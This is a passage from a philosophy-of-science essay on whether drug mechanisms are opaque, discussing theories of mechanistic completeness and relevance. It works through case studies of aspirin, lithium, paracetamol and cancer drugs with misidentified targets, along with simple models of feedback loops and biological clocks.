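An answer can also be complete without naming any particular part. Krickel and colleagues discuss a study in which Yu and colleagues treated the brain as a network of 90 regions. In people with Alzheimer's disease, the regions that are normally best connected, called hubs, had lost the most connections, and greater loss went with worse cognitive scores. Greater damage to the hubs could explain why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not, and a list of every patient's individual connections would add nothing relevant. The example is not ideal because the study found only correlations, but the point about detail holds if the damage does cause the deficits.

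One of several objections to this account of completeness comes from Krickel and colleagues. They say that Craver and Kaplan still treat explanation as something in the world, although contrasts are ways of representing the world. A cell's signal peaks at 30 millivolts, but the person who asks why it peaks there rather than higher supplies the contrast. If Krickel and colleagues are right, completeness depends partly on the question, just as relevance does.

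Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, had earlier raised a different problem. Textbooks describe a nerve cell in terms of channels and ions. One could instead describe it atom by atom, or divide it into four large chunks and say that the state of each changes the state of the next. All three descriptions can be true, and all contain organised parts that affect one another. Only the textbook one looks like a good explanation, and Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principle that selects it. *Making mechanism interesting* (2018) makes the related charge that mechanists have protected their claims by being strategically vague about how to apply them.

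The contrasts do not entirely solve Franklin-Hall's problem. They show which differences matter, but one can often describe the same difference in terms of channels, chunks or atoms. Kohár and Krickel answer that one should describe a mechanism down to the points where an intervention would produce the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues concede that this may depend on practical matters, such as which tools are available.

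This is not much of a drawback for pharmacology, because a drug's target is a point where a small intervention has a useful effect. The criterion therefore gives a reason to stop at the aldosterone receptor rather than go on to describe its atoms, but it does not reduce the number of steps between the receptor and the patient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* records Craver's admission that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and raises the question of what to make of an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever realise. The same question applies to Ratti and Zuchowski's "fully understand", since people can fall short of full understanding either because they cannot reach it or because reaching it would be a waste of time.

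### Testing which parts matter

Craver's best-known proposal for finding the relevant parts is *mutual manipulability*. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour if the part lies within the system, changing the part's activity changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. Sodium channels count as relevant to a nerve cell's firing because researchers can stop the cell from firing by blocking the channels, and can also make the cell fire and observe the channels open.

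Franklin-Hall uses an example to show why both directions are needed. Suppose the membrane around a nerve cell's receptor vibrates slightly whenever the cell receives a chemical signal, and the vibration has no further effect. Making the cell respond changes the vibration, but stopping the vibration would not change the response, so the vibration correctly fails the test. But as Franklin-Hall says of a similar requirement, a quarter of a nerve cell would pass, since one can manipulate it to affect something else. Interventions can identify details that have no effect, but they do not show how best to divide the rest of the mechanism into parts.

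The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other objections:

- *The test can miss relevant parts.* Craver offers it only as a sufficient condition. If a backup takes over when researchers disable a part, for instance, the behaviour may not change at all.
- *Nobody can change the whole without also changing its parts.* The behaviour of the whole consists of what the parts do, so an experiment cannot separate the two in the way that it separates an ordinary cause from its effect.
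- *It may be circular.* One has to know that a part lies within the mechanism, but the mechanism's boundaries depend on which parts are relevant.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich responded in 2021 by treating a component as something that lies causally between a mechanism's input and its output. On this view, the experiments test for ordinary causes. Researchers supply the input and observe the part, then change the part and observe the output. This answers the second objection fairly well but does not address backups.

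Even a perfect test of relevance could show that each part on a list matters without showing that the list is complete. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore proposes a test of sufficiency, in which researchers put the known parts and their measured properties into a mathematical model and see whether it produces the phenomenon.

Suppose a cell makes 100 molecules of some protein per minute and breaks down 1% of those present per minute. The number of molecules N then changes at the rate

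dN/dt = 100 − 0.01N,

and it settles where this is zero, at 10,000. If biologists count about 10,000 molecules in real cells, then making and breaking down are enough to account for the level. If they count 5,000, they have missed something, such as another process that removes a further 1% per minute.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If one missing process doubled production and another doubled losses, the level would still be 10,000 and the model would look complete. A successful model shows that the listed parts *could* produce the phenomenon, so on its own it remains a how-possibly account. Offsetting omissions like these are less likely if the model agrees with many different measurements.

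### Why the number of parts does not settle the matter

Ratti and Zuchowski's claim about sketches is true by definition. A sketch has gaps, so nobody can fully understand a mechanism through it, however few parts the mechanism has. But the gaps can be temporary. Biologists found the step missing from Zamecnik's diagram within about ten years.

Their claim about schemas is also true by definition if "fully" means knowing every detail, because every schema leaves something out. The claim then doesn't depend on the enormous complexity in step 1 of the argument.

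If "fully" means knowing everything relevant to a given question, the claim may well be false. The genetic code is a good counterexample to the idea that large numbers are enough to make it true. There are four bases, and the cell reads them three at a time, so a table of 4³ = 64 entries gives the amino acid or stop signal for every possible triplet. There are about 10^130 possible proteins 100 amino acids long, but a student with the table can work out the amino acid order of any of them from its coding sequence. The table omits nearly everything that happens in the cell, but the student doesn't need those details to answer this question. The table is far from sufficient for other questions, such as how the finished chain folds.

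The word "alone" is also a problem, because Humphreys' definition of opacity concerns what a person knows, and people usually know more than a single diagram contains, as Zamecnik did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Hochstein argues that most explanations require many different models, which may contradict each other because each simplifies differently. One schema's failure to explain a mechanism by itself is therefore only weak evidence that the mechanism is opaque.

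None of this proves that only a few parts of a drug's mechanism are relevant. For some drugs and some questions, a great many may be, and one has to study the drug to find out.

Ratti and Zuchowski could object, with good reason, that nobody can tell which omitted details are irrelevant without examining them. Kohár and Krickel's procedure begins by finding all the parts of a mechanism, then all the mechanisms that would have had a different result. Krickel and colleagues call this procedure an ideal and admit that real research is messier. Watson's diagram also supports the objection. It had no visible gap, so nobody could have discovered by studying it that cells do not use the holes.

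However, researchers can often rule out many details at once. Zamecnik's diagram refers to enzymes from the liquid left after a centrifuge spins broken cells at 105,000 times the force of gravity. Biochemists separated cells into fractions this way and looked for the ones that could still build radioactive amino acids into protein. Nothing in the discarded fractions was needed for that, so they didn't have to identify the molecules in them one by one.

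Natural variation can also provide evidence that a detail does not matter. Belozersky and Spirin did not need to know what ribosomal RNA does to provide evidence that it does not determine the differences between proteins. Similarly, patients differ in many molecular details. If a drug lowers blood pressure in nearly all of them, most of those differences cannot matter much to whether it works, although they may affect how well it works.

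The objection also equates being unsure whether one has missed something with having missed something. A pharmacologist might know every relevant element of a mechanism but be unable to prove that the list is complete. By Humphreys' definition, the mechanism would not be opaque to her, though she would have good reason to keep testing.

The objection is strongest for questions about whole patients. A part that makes no difference in a test tube may matter in a living kidney, and in either setting a part's role can go unnoticed if a backup takes over when the part is removed. Researchers also cannot remove half the contents of a patient's kidney cells to see whether spironolactone still works.

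## How much is known of four drug mechanisms

These difficulties vary greatly from drug to drug. Pharmacologists can trace aspirin's effect on clotting to a single amino acid, but they still do not agree on where lithium acts, though doctors have treated patients with it for more than 75 years.

### Aspirin

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and people took it for seven decades before anyone could explain how it worked. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane found that it stops tissues from making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and swelling. Cells make prostaglandins from arachidonic acid, a fatty acid in their membranes, using the enzyme cyclooxygenase.

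*Aspirin*, a review of the drug's pharmacology, describes how the drug blocks a long, narrow channel in the enzyme. Near the far end of the channel are two amino acids, tyrosine 385 and serine 530 (the numbers give their positions in the protein chain). Arachidonic acid has to reach the tyrosine, but aspirin transfers an acetyl group, a small cluster of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms, to the serine, where it blocks the way. The acetyl group stays there, unlike other drugs of this type, such as flurbiprofen, which also keep arachidonic acid out of the channel but eventually drift away.

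This permanence matters most in platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to start a blood clot. Platelets need cyclooxygenase to make thromboxane, which promotes clumping. Most cells recover from aspirin by making new cyclooxygenase, but *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* explains that platelets cannot do this because they have no nucleus. A platelet exposed to aspirin therefore makes no thromboxane for the rest of its life.

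That explains why one small tablet a day is enough. Aspirin's half-life in the body is only about 20 minutes, according to *Antiplatelet Monotherapies for Long-Term Secondary Prevention Following Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*. A 75-milligram tablet contains about 250 billion billion molecules, and after 24 hours, or 72 half-lives, the expected number left is about 0.05. But platelets live for about ten days, so the body replaces about a tenth of them each day, and roughly nine in ten are still disabled when the patient takes the next tablet.

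The dose can be small for two other reasons. Aspirin reaches platelets in the vein that runs from the gut to the liver, where its concentration is high because the liver has not yet broken it down. Platelets also rely on COX-1, one of the two main forms of cyclooxygenase. *Mechanistic and Pharmacological Issues of Aspirin as an Anticancer Agent* reports that, in tests on human blood, aspirin was more than 100 times as potent against COX-1 in platelets as against the other form, COX-2, in certain white blood cells. As little as 30 milligrams can stop platelets from clumping, while pain relief takes about ten times as much.

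Researchers found the enzyme in platelets without cataloguing everything else in them. *Beyond COX-1* describes how they made aspirin with a radioactive acetyl group and traced the radioactivity. Less than 0.1% of it entered the platelets, and most of that was on three proteins. On two of these, the radioactivity kept rising with more aspirin, but on the third, which turned out to be COX-1, it levelled off at realistic concentrations, as expected if each molecule had one site for an acetyl group and all the sites had filled.

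The description can also be used to predict how drugs interact. Ibuprofen occupies the same channel for a few hours. If someone takes it shortly before aspirin, the aspirin cannot reach the serine, and the body breaks the aspirin down before the ibuprofen leaves. The patient can lose some of aspirin's protection, and doctors warn about this.

Pharmacologists can explain nearly every step by which a low daily dose of aspirin stops platelets from clumping, but there are still gaps in what is known about the drug. Aspirin attaches acetyl groups to many other proteins, and *Acetylsalicylic Acid* divides its actions into those that depend on cyclooxygenase and those that do not. Nobody can calculate from the shape of the channel how many heart attacks aspirin will prevent or which patients will bleed, so researchers needed clinical trials to investigate these effects.

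### Lithium

Lithium, a single charged atom that patients swallow as a salt, is about as simple as a drug can be. Doctors use it mainly for bipolar disorder, in which people swing between mania and depression. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it helped patients with mania. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, notes that Cade got the idea from theories about uric acid that were completely false.

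One of the main explanations of how lithium works concerns inositol, a sugar-like molecule. Nerve cells use inositol to build messengers that pass signals on inside the cell, and they recycle it with an enzyme called inositol monophosphatase, which lithium inhibits. Cells that are signalling heavily use the most inositol, so on this hypothesis lithium should calm overactive cells and have little effect on the others.

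A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis. Lithium inhibits the enzyme at about 0.8 millimolar, within the range doctors usually aim for in a patient's blood (roughly 0.6 to 1.2). Belmaker's laboratory found that mice lacking the gene for one form of the enzyme behaved in some ways like mice on lithium, and that giving rodents inositol reversed some of lithium's effects on their behaviour. *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* reports that valproate and carbamazepine, two other drugs for bipolar disorder with quite different structures, also lower inositol. Valproate does so through a different enzyme, which makes coincidence less likely.

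But the hypothesis failed an important test with ebselen, another compound that inhibits inositol monophosphatase and lowers inositol in the brain. If the hypothesis is right, ebselen should act like lithium, but in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that it did not reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests on animals. Belmaker says the hypothesis also predicted that inositol would work as an antidote to lithium poisoning, and it did not.

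The main rival hypothesis is that lithium works by inhibiting glycogen synthase kinase-3 (GSK-3), an enzyme involved in metabolism, gene activity and cell death. According to *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, lithium can occupy a site on GSK-3 that normally holds magnesium, and it may also inhibit the enzyme indirectly. Valproate inhibits GSK-3 as well. However, direct inhibition takes about 2.1 millimolar of lithium, a level that would put patients in danger of poisoning. Inhibiting GSK-3 may therefore explain lithium's toxicity better than its benefits, unless most of the inhibition is indirect.

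Belmaker also objects that more than 20 years of research on GSK-3 have not produced a new drug. This objection is weaker because, by his own account, nobody has developed a selective inhibitor that enters the brain and is suitable for clinical testing, so the GSK-3 hypothesis has not yet been put to the test that the inositol hypothesis failed. That test was done in animals, which Belmaker suspects may be poor models of the illness.

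A third hypothesis, dating from the 1980s, concerns cyclic AMP, another messenger. Belmaker's laboratory found that ordinary doses of lithium completely blocked the cyclic AMP response to adrenaline in patients. In rat brain tissue, however, lithium's effect on this system depended heavily on how much magnesium the researchers had added.

Recent work has mostly added to the list of possible mechanisms. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reviews newer evidence that lithium affects the immune system, daily rhythms, the protective ends of chromosomes, and mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Other researchers have measured its effects on thousands of genes at once, or grown nerve cells from patients' skin and found complex changes in how easily the cells fire. One study, *Inositol-Dependent Alleviation of Lithium-Induced Embryonic Neurotoxicity in Mice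 Through the GSK3β/β-Catenin/CyclinD1 Pathway*, connects the two main hypotheses. It reports that inositol reduced lithium's damage to the developing nervous system in mouse embryos through a pathway that includes GSK-3. But this evidence concerns harm to embryos and may not carry over to mood in adults.

Belmaker is sceptical of the newest claims, especially the claim that tiny doses of lithium could prevent Alzheimer's disease by inhibiting GSK-3. He says the concentrations in such studies were often 1,000 times lower than any that biochemists have shown to inhibit the enzyme. He also points out that when psychiatrists studied the breakdown of brain chemicals such as noradrenaline in the 1960s and 1970s, they found that lithium affected it. They later found effects on receptors, then on messengers inside the cell, then on gene activity, then on the survival of nerve cells. Lithium may have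 all these effects, but researchers may also have found whatever they were equipped to look for.

So biologists know many things that lithium does in the body, but nobody knows which of them relieve the illness. This exposes an ambiguity in Humphreys' definition. If the inositol hypothesis is right after all, biologists already know many of the relevant elements but don't know that they are the relevant ones. Whether that counts as "knowing every epistemically relevant element" depends on what it means to know an element, which Beisbart found unclear in the definition.

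Belmaker gives several reasons why lithium's mechanism has been so hard to find. Many drugs bind to a particular receptor at nanomolar concentrations, while lithium works at concentrations about a million times higher, where it affects many systems at once and may act through several of them together. Bipolar disorder may also be several illnesses, in which case lithium could work differently in different patients.

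The hypotheses let doctors predict very little. No laboratory test shows in advance who will respond to lithium, and a genetic study of 2,563 patients found only one region of the genome associated with response. Doctors know which blood levels are safe because of measurements in animals and patients, not because of the hypotheses. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou began these measurements with dogs.

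### Paracetamol

Doctors have used paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, for more than a century. *Paracetamol and NSAIDs in Cancer Pain Management* gives an estimate of nearly 6,300 tonnes sold each year in the United Kingdom, enough for about 12.6 billion tablets of 500 milligrams. Pharmacologists can explain fairly well how it lowers a fever, but not how it relieves pain.

During a fever, prostaglandins in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, raise the temperature that the body tries to maintain. *Computational Insights into the Molecular Synergy of Paracetamol and Codeine* describes how paracetamol lowers this temperature again by reducing the production of one of them, prostaglandin E2. Paracetamol does little to reduce swelling, which counts against the natural assumption that it relieves pain as aspirin does, by blocking cyclooxygenase throughout the body.

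In the early 1970s Vane and the pharmacologist Rod Flower suggested that paracetamol blocks prostaglandin production mainly in the brain. Others later proposed a third form of cyclooxygenase, COX-3, as its specific target. This would have explained the drug simply, by its action on one enzyme in one organ. *Paracetamol*, a history of research on the drug, reports that later studies largely failed to show that COX-3 matters in humans.

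Many researchers now favour a longer route. The liver turns some of the paracetamol into a smaller molecule, p-aminophenol. An enzyme in the brain joins this to arachidonic acid to make AM404, which activates a receptor called TRPV1. Activating TRPV1 in the brain relieves pain, according to *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management*, even though activating it in the skin or other tissues causes pain. The same review cites several studies in which the brain chemical serotonin is also involved.

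Researchers have also proposed other mechanisms. In 2011 one group found that products of paracetamol activate a related receptor, TRPA1, in the spinal cord, though other research disputes this, according to The Scientist. In 2025 Alexander Binshtok, Avi Priel and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported that AM404 also forms outside the brain, in the nerves that detect pain. There it blocks sodium channels, so the nerves send fewer pain signals to the brain.

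The COX-3 hypothesis has fared badly, but the other proposals could all be partly right. AM404 could act on TRPV1 in the brain, and TRPV1 could in turn affect the cells that release serotonin, while other AM404 molecules block sodium channels in the nerves. Researchers do not know how much of the pain relief each route provides in a person with a headache. Until they do, each proposal is a how-possibly account of ordinary pain relief, even if its chemistry is correct.

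How paracetamol relieves pain is still opaque, but how an overdose poisons the liver is fairly transparent. The liver converts part of the drug into a toxic by-product, which it neutralises with glutathione. In an overdose the glutathione runs out and liver cells die. Doctors therefore give acetylcysteine, which helps the liver make more glutathione.

### Cancer drugs with the wrong target

Researchers at least know that their explanations of how lithium and paracetamol work are incomplete. In 2019, a group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York showed that the explanations for a set of experimental cancer drugs seemed complete but were wrong.

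The work began with MELK, a protein that many tumours contain in large amounts. Dozens of papers had described it as essential to cancer cells, and a drug against it was in clinical trials. The biologist Jason Sheltzer and his colleagues removed the protein by using CRISPR to cut and disable its gene. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* reports that cancer cells from all 13 lines tested grew without MELK, and that the drug still stopped these cells from dividing.

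Earlier researchers had mostly relied on RNA interference, which leaves a gene in place but intercepts the RNA copies that the cell makes from it. This method often intercepts the copies of other genes too. In one search for genes involved in cell division, the 34 most promising results all came from molecules that had accidentally lowered the level of a different protein, Mad2. MELK levels were also misleading because cells make most of their MELK while dividing, so any treatment that stops division lowers MELK, even if MELK has nothing to do with why the cells stopped.

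In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) then tested whether MELK was an isolated case, using ten drugs with six other supposed targets. Damon Runyon, a foundation that helped fund Sheltzer, reports in *Cancer Drugs Missing their Targets* (2019) that more than 180 earlier studies had identified these targets as essential in cancer. The trials of the drugs involved about 1,000 patients.

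Lin and colleagues first deleted the gene for each drug's target from cancer cells. The cells kept growing, so they did not need these proteins. The researchers then gave the drugs to the cells that lacked the targets. A drug that kills by blocking a protein should not harm a cell without that protein, but the medical news service MDedge reports that all ten drugs killed cells in every such line the researchers examined. One of them, PAC-1, was supposed to work by activating a protein called caspase-3, but it worked just as well in cells that had none.

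The second part is the stronger evidence. Cells may survive the loss of a protein because a backup takes over, but a drug that acts only on that protein has no target once the protein is gone. However, Lin and colleagues used well-established cell lines, and tumours in patients may behave differently.

They also found that the true target of one drug, OTS964, is a protein called CDK11. Its developers had designed it to block a different protein, PBK. The group exposed cancer cells to a very high concentration of OTS964 and waited for resistant cells to appear. Cancer cells mutate often, and a cell survives if it has a mutation that protects it from the drug. Medical Xpress' *Cancer drugs don't always work as intended, researchers warn* (2019) compares such a mutation to rust that stops a lock from taking its key. Every resistant line had a mutation in CDK11, and when the researchers put these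 mutations into fresh cells, those cells became resistant too.

Julian, Crozier and colleagues (2025) have since tested this much further in *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers*. OTS964 halves CDK11's activity at a concentration of 49 nanomolar, while CDK9, the next most sensitive relative, requires 650 nanomolar for the same effect. Other researchers have worked out the structure of OTS964 bound to CDK11, which shows almost atom by atom where the drug sits in the protein.

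After identifying CDK11 as the right target, researchers still had to find out what it does. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it has to cut out stretches called introns before it can use the copy to make a protein. Blazek (2023), in *Therapeutic potential of CDK11 in cancer*, discusses a study showing that OTS964 stops the cell's cutting machinery from being activated. Julian and colleagues found uncut introns in the RNA from hundreds of genes in treated cells. The drug did not have this effect in cells with a resistant form of CDK11, so the effect must come from blocking CDK11 and not from something else OTS964 does.

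Researchers are less sure how this kills the cell. The protein p53, which can make damaged cells stop dividing or die, was an obvious candidate because its level rises quickly after treatment with OTS964. *CDK11 inhibition induces cytoplasmic p21 WAF1 splice variant by p53 stabilisation* reports the effects of deleting p53 from two kinds of cancer cell.

In that study, when cells lacked p53, the concentration of OTS964 that halved their viability rose from 49 to 68 nanomolar in one kind of cell and fell slightly, from 54 to 49, in the other. The cells were about as vulnerable to the drug without p53 as with it, so something other than p53 must cause most of the damage.

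OTS964 could still be useful despite the mistake about its target. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* reports that mice with a human kidney tumour survived for a median of 46.5 days on the drug, against 37 days without it. But Julian and colleagues found that blocking CDK11 itself caused widespread harm in mice. They had developed a new CDK11 inhibitor and gave it to mice engineered to show which side effects came from blocking CDK11 and which from effects on other proteins. A more selective CDK11 inhibitor would therefore not prevent this harm, and nobody could have learned this while they believed that the drug's target was PBK.

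### How many drugs have no known target

Two older figures suggest that ignorance about drugs is common. The pharmacologist Jürgen Drews reported in 2000 that 7% of approved drugs had no defined molecular target. In 2006 John Overington and colleagues could not assign a target to about 18% of the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, found that much of this ignorance was due to poor record-keeping. They started with 1,382 approved drugs in the DrugBank database, 127 of which had no main target on record. They set aside 49 of these, such as drugs for the skin, drugs that do not act on a protein, and very large molecules. For the other 78, they used a computer program that compares a drug's structure with those of molecules that bind to known targets.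 They then searched the literature and often found a plausible target already published. After this search and an update to the database, only 13 drugs, or just under 1%, still had no target. In a separate collection of 1,431 drugs from around the world, the number without a target fell from 352 to 44, or about 3%.

Metformin, which doctors prescribe to millions of people with type 2 diabetes, was one of the drugs still without a target. It entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and how it works is still unclear, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*.

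The 1% figure is easy to misread because Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues accepted a target if it made sense given the drug's use, and they describe the targets they predicted as no more than "reasonable". They also warn that identifying a target does not establish a mechanism of action, and that a drug may need several targets to have its effect. Under their standard for accepting targets, a database could list inositol monophosphatase as lithium's target and stop counting lithium as unexplained, without anyone understanding better how it works.

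Some of the targets on record were also wrong. DrugBank listed histamine and muscarinic receptors as targets of the nausea drug benzquinamide, and pharmacologists generally accepted this. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence for it in the literature. When they tested the drug, it barely affected those receptors even at a high concentration. It did bind to dopamine receptors, an accepted target for nausea drugs.

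Santos, Ursu and colleagues reviewed the approved drugs again, up to June 2015, in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*. They listed 893 human and microbial targets for 1,578 drugs and complained that the literature often defines drug targets poorly.

All these figures count targets. The share of drugs without an agreed *mechanism* must be higher, but nobody can state it without first deciding how many of the steps between a drug's target and its effect on the patient an account has to cover. This probably explains why the German pharmaceutical chemist Peter Imming's assessment sounds much gloomier than the 1% figure. He told The Scientist that few drugs would be left if we threw out those whose molecular mechanisms we don't know. He also thinks almost all good drugs have several mechanisms.

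For *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, Sadri reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and found that only 9.4% of small-molecule drugs came from tests against a chosen target. Researchers found the rest in other ways, such as by observing effects on animals or whole tissues. Sadri argues that even the drugs in the 9.4% owe their benefits partly to effects on proteins their designers did not intend to target. If this is right, many one-line entries in the databases are true but leave out part of the explanation.

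### What US labelling rules require

The FDA does not require companies to explain how a drug works before approving it, but its labelling rules do require them to disclose when they cannot. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) required the label to state that information was lacking if nobody knew the drug's mode of action or if important data were missing on how the human body processes the drug.

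The current rule for newer drugs, in the eCFR, keeps this requirement under the heading "Mechanism of action". It calls for a summary of the *established* mechanism in humans at various levels, from the receptor to the whole body, which is much more than the name of a target. For older drugs, a company may also use animal and laboratory data if they are essential to describing how the drug works.

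A reader still cannot tell from such a statement whether researchers have no idea how a drug works or, as with lithium, have a dozen ideas and no way to choose between them. The rule also offers limited protection against mistakes like the one about PBK, because a company that believes in the wrong target does not know it has anything to admit.

### Whether the number of parts explains the difference

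Aspirin's mechanism is better understood than lithium's, though both drugs act in the same body, with the same millions of entities and activities. That number alone is therefore not enough to put a mechanism beyond human understanding.

The differences between aspirin and lithium suggest better explanations for why more is known about how aspirin works. Aspirin permanently alters one protein, and researchers can draw blood and watch in a test tube whether the platelets clump. Lithium makes no such permanent change and affects many systems at once. Its main benefit is a change in mood over weeks or months, which researchers can't reproduce in a test tube.

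Ratti and Zuchowski could reply that the comparison is unfair because the account of aspirin stops at the platelet, whereas the route from inositol to mood runs through the whole brain, where one would expect millions of relevant parts. The reply is reasonable, and it makes lithium one of their best possible examples. But it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, one limited to drugs whose effects are as remote and hard to measure as a change in mood.

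Even for lithium, decades of failure are weak evidence that the ignorance is permanent. Belmaker says the gap may not be temporary, and 77 years have passed since Cade's report. But aspirin was on sale for 72 years before Vane's discovery, and somebody writing in 1970 could have made the same case about it. Lithium researchers have had far better tools for most of that time, though, so their failure is stronger evidence than the failure to explain aspirin was.

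The cancer drugs raise a different problem for judging how opaque a mechanism is. Like Watson's diagram of protein synthesis, the account of OTS964 before 2019 had no visible gap. An oncologist who accepted it would have denied that the mechanism was opaque, but by Humphreys' definition it was, because she did not know about CDK11. Lin and colleagues exposed the mistake with a fairly simple experiment in which they deleted one gene and added the drug.

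## Why knowing the parts may not show what the whole does

The developers of OTS964 misidentified the drug's target. But even someone with a complete and correct list of a mechanism's parts may be unable to work out what the mechanism will do, because the outcome can depend on how strongly the parts act on one another. This happens easily when a drug acts on a feedback loop, but is much less of a problem when the effect simply follows the drug's concentration.

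### An effect that follows the concentration

Pharmacologists often describe the effect E of a drug at concentration C with the equation

E = Emax × Cⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + Cⁿ).

Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce, and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it. The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, determines how steeply the effect rises with concentration. The effect is 10% of Emax when (C/EC50)ⁿ is 1/9, and 90% when it is 9. Going from 10% to 90% therefore requires concentration to rise by a factor of 81^(1/n), which is 81 if n is 1 but only 3 if n is 4.

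The schema "a drug binds to a receptor, and the binding triggers an effect" omits how steeply the effect changes with concentration, which matters to patients. If the Hill coefficient, n, is 4 and the concentration falls to a third, the effect can fall from 90% of its maximum to 10%. Once pharmacologists have measured n, the maximum effect (Emax) and the concentration that produces half of it (EC50), they can easily calculate the effect at any concentration. The effect also depends only on the present concentration, so when the concentration returns to an earlier value, the effect does too.

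### A drug that acts on a loop

Many drugs act on systems that respond to them. When spironolactone makes a patient lose sodium and water, the kidneys release more of the enzyme renin. This leads the body to make more aldosterone, which competes with the drug for the same receptor. A diagram can show that one route lowers blood pressure and the other works against it, but not which is stronger.

Loops in which a substance promotes its own production can behave more strangely. Suppose x is the amount of such a protein in a cell, and

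dx/dt = x²/(1 + x²) − bx.

The first term is the rate at which the cell makes the protein, and the second is the rate at which it removes it. A drug raises the removal rate b. The amount is steady when production equals removal, which is always true at x = 0. If b is below 0.50, it is also true at

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4b²)) / (2b).

The larger of these two values is stable, so the cell returns to it after a small disturbance. The smaller one is a threshold, and if x falls below it, x keeps falling to 0.

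| Removal rate b | Upper steady state | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.48 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| above 0.50 | none | none |

Without the drug, b is 0.40 and x is 2. A dose that raises b by a fifth, to 0.48, lowers x by a third. A slightly larger dose takes b above 0.50, where the upper steady state no longer exists, and x falls towards 0. If the patient then stops taking the drug, b returns to 0.40 but x does not return to 2, because x is now below the threshold.

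The length of treatment also matters. If the drug raises b to 0.60, x takes about 10.7 units of time to fall from 2 to 0.50. A patient who stops after 10 units gets all of the protein back, but one who stops after 12 loses it permanently.

The arrow diagram for this mechanism has an arrow from the protein to its own production and another from the drug to the protein's removal. The same diagram also fits a slightly different equation:

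dx/dt = x/(1 + x) − bx.

Here the steady amount is 1/b − 1. It falls smoothly from 1.5 to 0.67 as b rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and it climbs back to 1.5 when the patient stops the drug. So the treatment has a temporary effect in this case and a permanent effect in the other, and nobody could tell from the diagram which to expect.

But anyone who has the equation needs only school algebra to find the steady states. The example shows that a diagram can be inadequate even when it includes every part, but not that the mechanism is beyond human understanding.

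### Dynamic mechanistic explanation

Few biological loops are this simple, and researchers usually need a computer to work out how they behave. In *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe how biologists take a mechanism apart in the laboratory, then put it back together as equations whose variables and terms stand for properties of the parts and what they do. Running the equations on a computer shows whether the parts would produce the phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this *dynamic mechanistic explanation*.

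Their main example is the body clock of the fruit fly. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash proposed that a protein called PER enters the cell's nucleus and inhibits the gene that codes for it. As PER builds up, it inhibits the gene, and the cell makes less PER. The existing PER then breaks down, and the gene becomes active again. With suitable delays, this cycle could take about 24 hours. But many processes that rise and fall at first gradually settle at a constant level, and nobody can tell whether this one would by going through the steps in their head.

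Brian Goodwin had studied a similar loop in 1965 with three equations, for a gene's RNA, the resulting protein and a molecule that represses the gene. The crucial number was again a Hill coefficient, which here reflects how many repressor molecules have to act together. Goodwin ran simulations on an analog computer and concluded that the swings could continue indefinitely if this number was 2 or 3. Three years later J. S. Griffith worked from the same diagram and found that Goodwin was wrong, despite his simulations. The coefficient had to be about nine or more, which biologists considered unrealistic.

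In 1995 Albert Goldbeter adapted Goodwin's model to PER, using five equations. With some values for the rates, the amount of PER soon became constant, but with others, which Goldbeter argued were biologically plausible, it kept rising and falling every 24 hours. Changing the maximum rate at which the cell breaks down PER could shift the period to anywhere between 19.3 and 64 hours. This suggested why some mutant flies have fast or slow clocks.

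Yet PER lacks the section it would need to bind to DNA, so it cannot inhibit its own gene directly. Over the next ten years, biologists found many other parts of the clock, including some that complete the loop. Goldbeter's model had produced the right rhythm with parts missing, so its success established only a how-possibly account, as Watson's diagram did for protein synthesis.

Even a correct model of one cell does not explain how an animal keeps time. David Welsh and colleagues isolated neurons from the part of the brain that acts as the mammalian clock and found that their rhythms had periods from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, whereas a whole animal's rhythm is far more regular. Didier Gonze and colleagues later simulated 1,000 clock cells that all released a signalling molecule. The cells' periods varied widely when they did not respond to the molecule, but the cells synchronised when they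 responded moderately. The regular rhythm therefore depends on how strongly the cells are connected as well as on what is inside each one.

### Explaining a switch without following the steps

A simulation follows a mechanism from one starting point. Brigandt argues in *Explanation of Molecular Processes without Tracking Mechanism Operation* that for some questions this is the wrong kind of explanation, however many simulations one runs. He discusses bifurcation analysis as an alternative. A bifurcation is a point at which the number or type of a system's steady states changes. The protein example has a saddle-node bifurcation at b = 0.50, where the upper steady state and the threshold meet and disappear.

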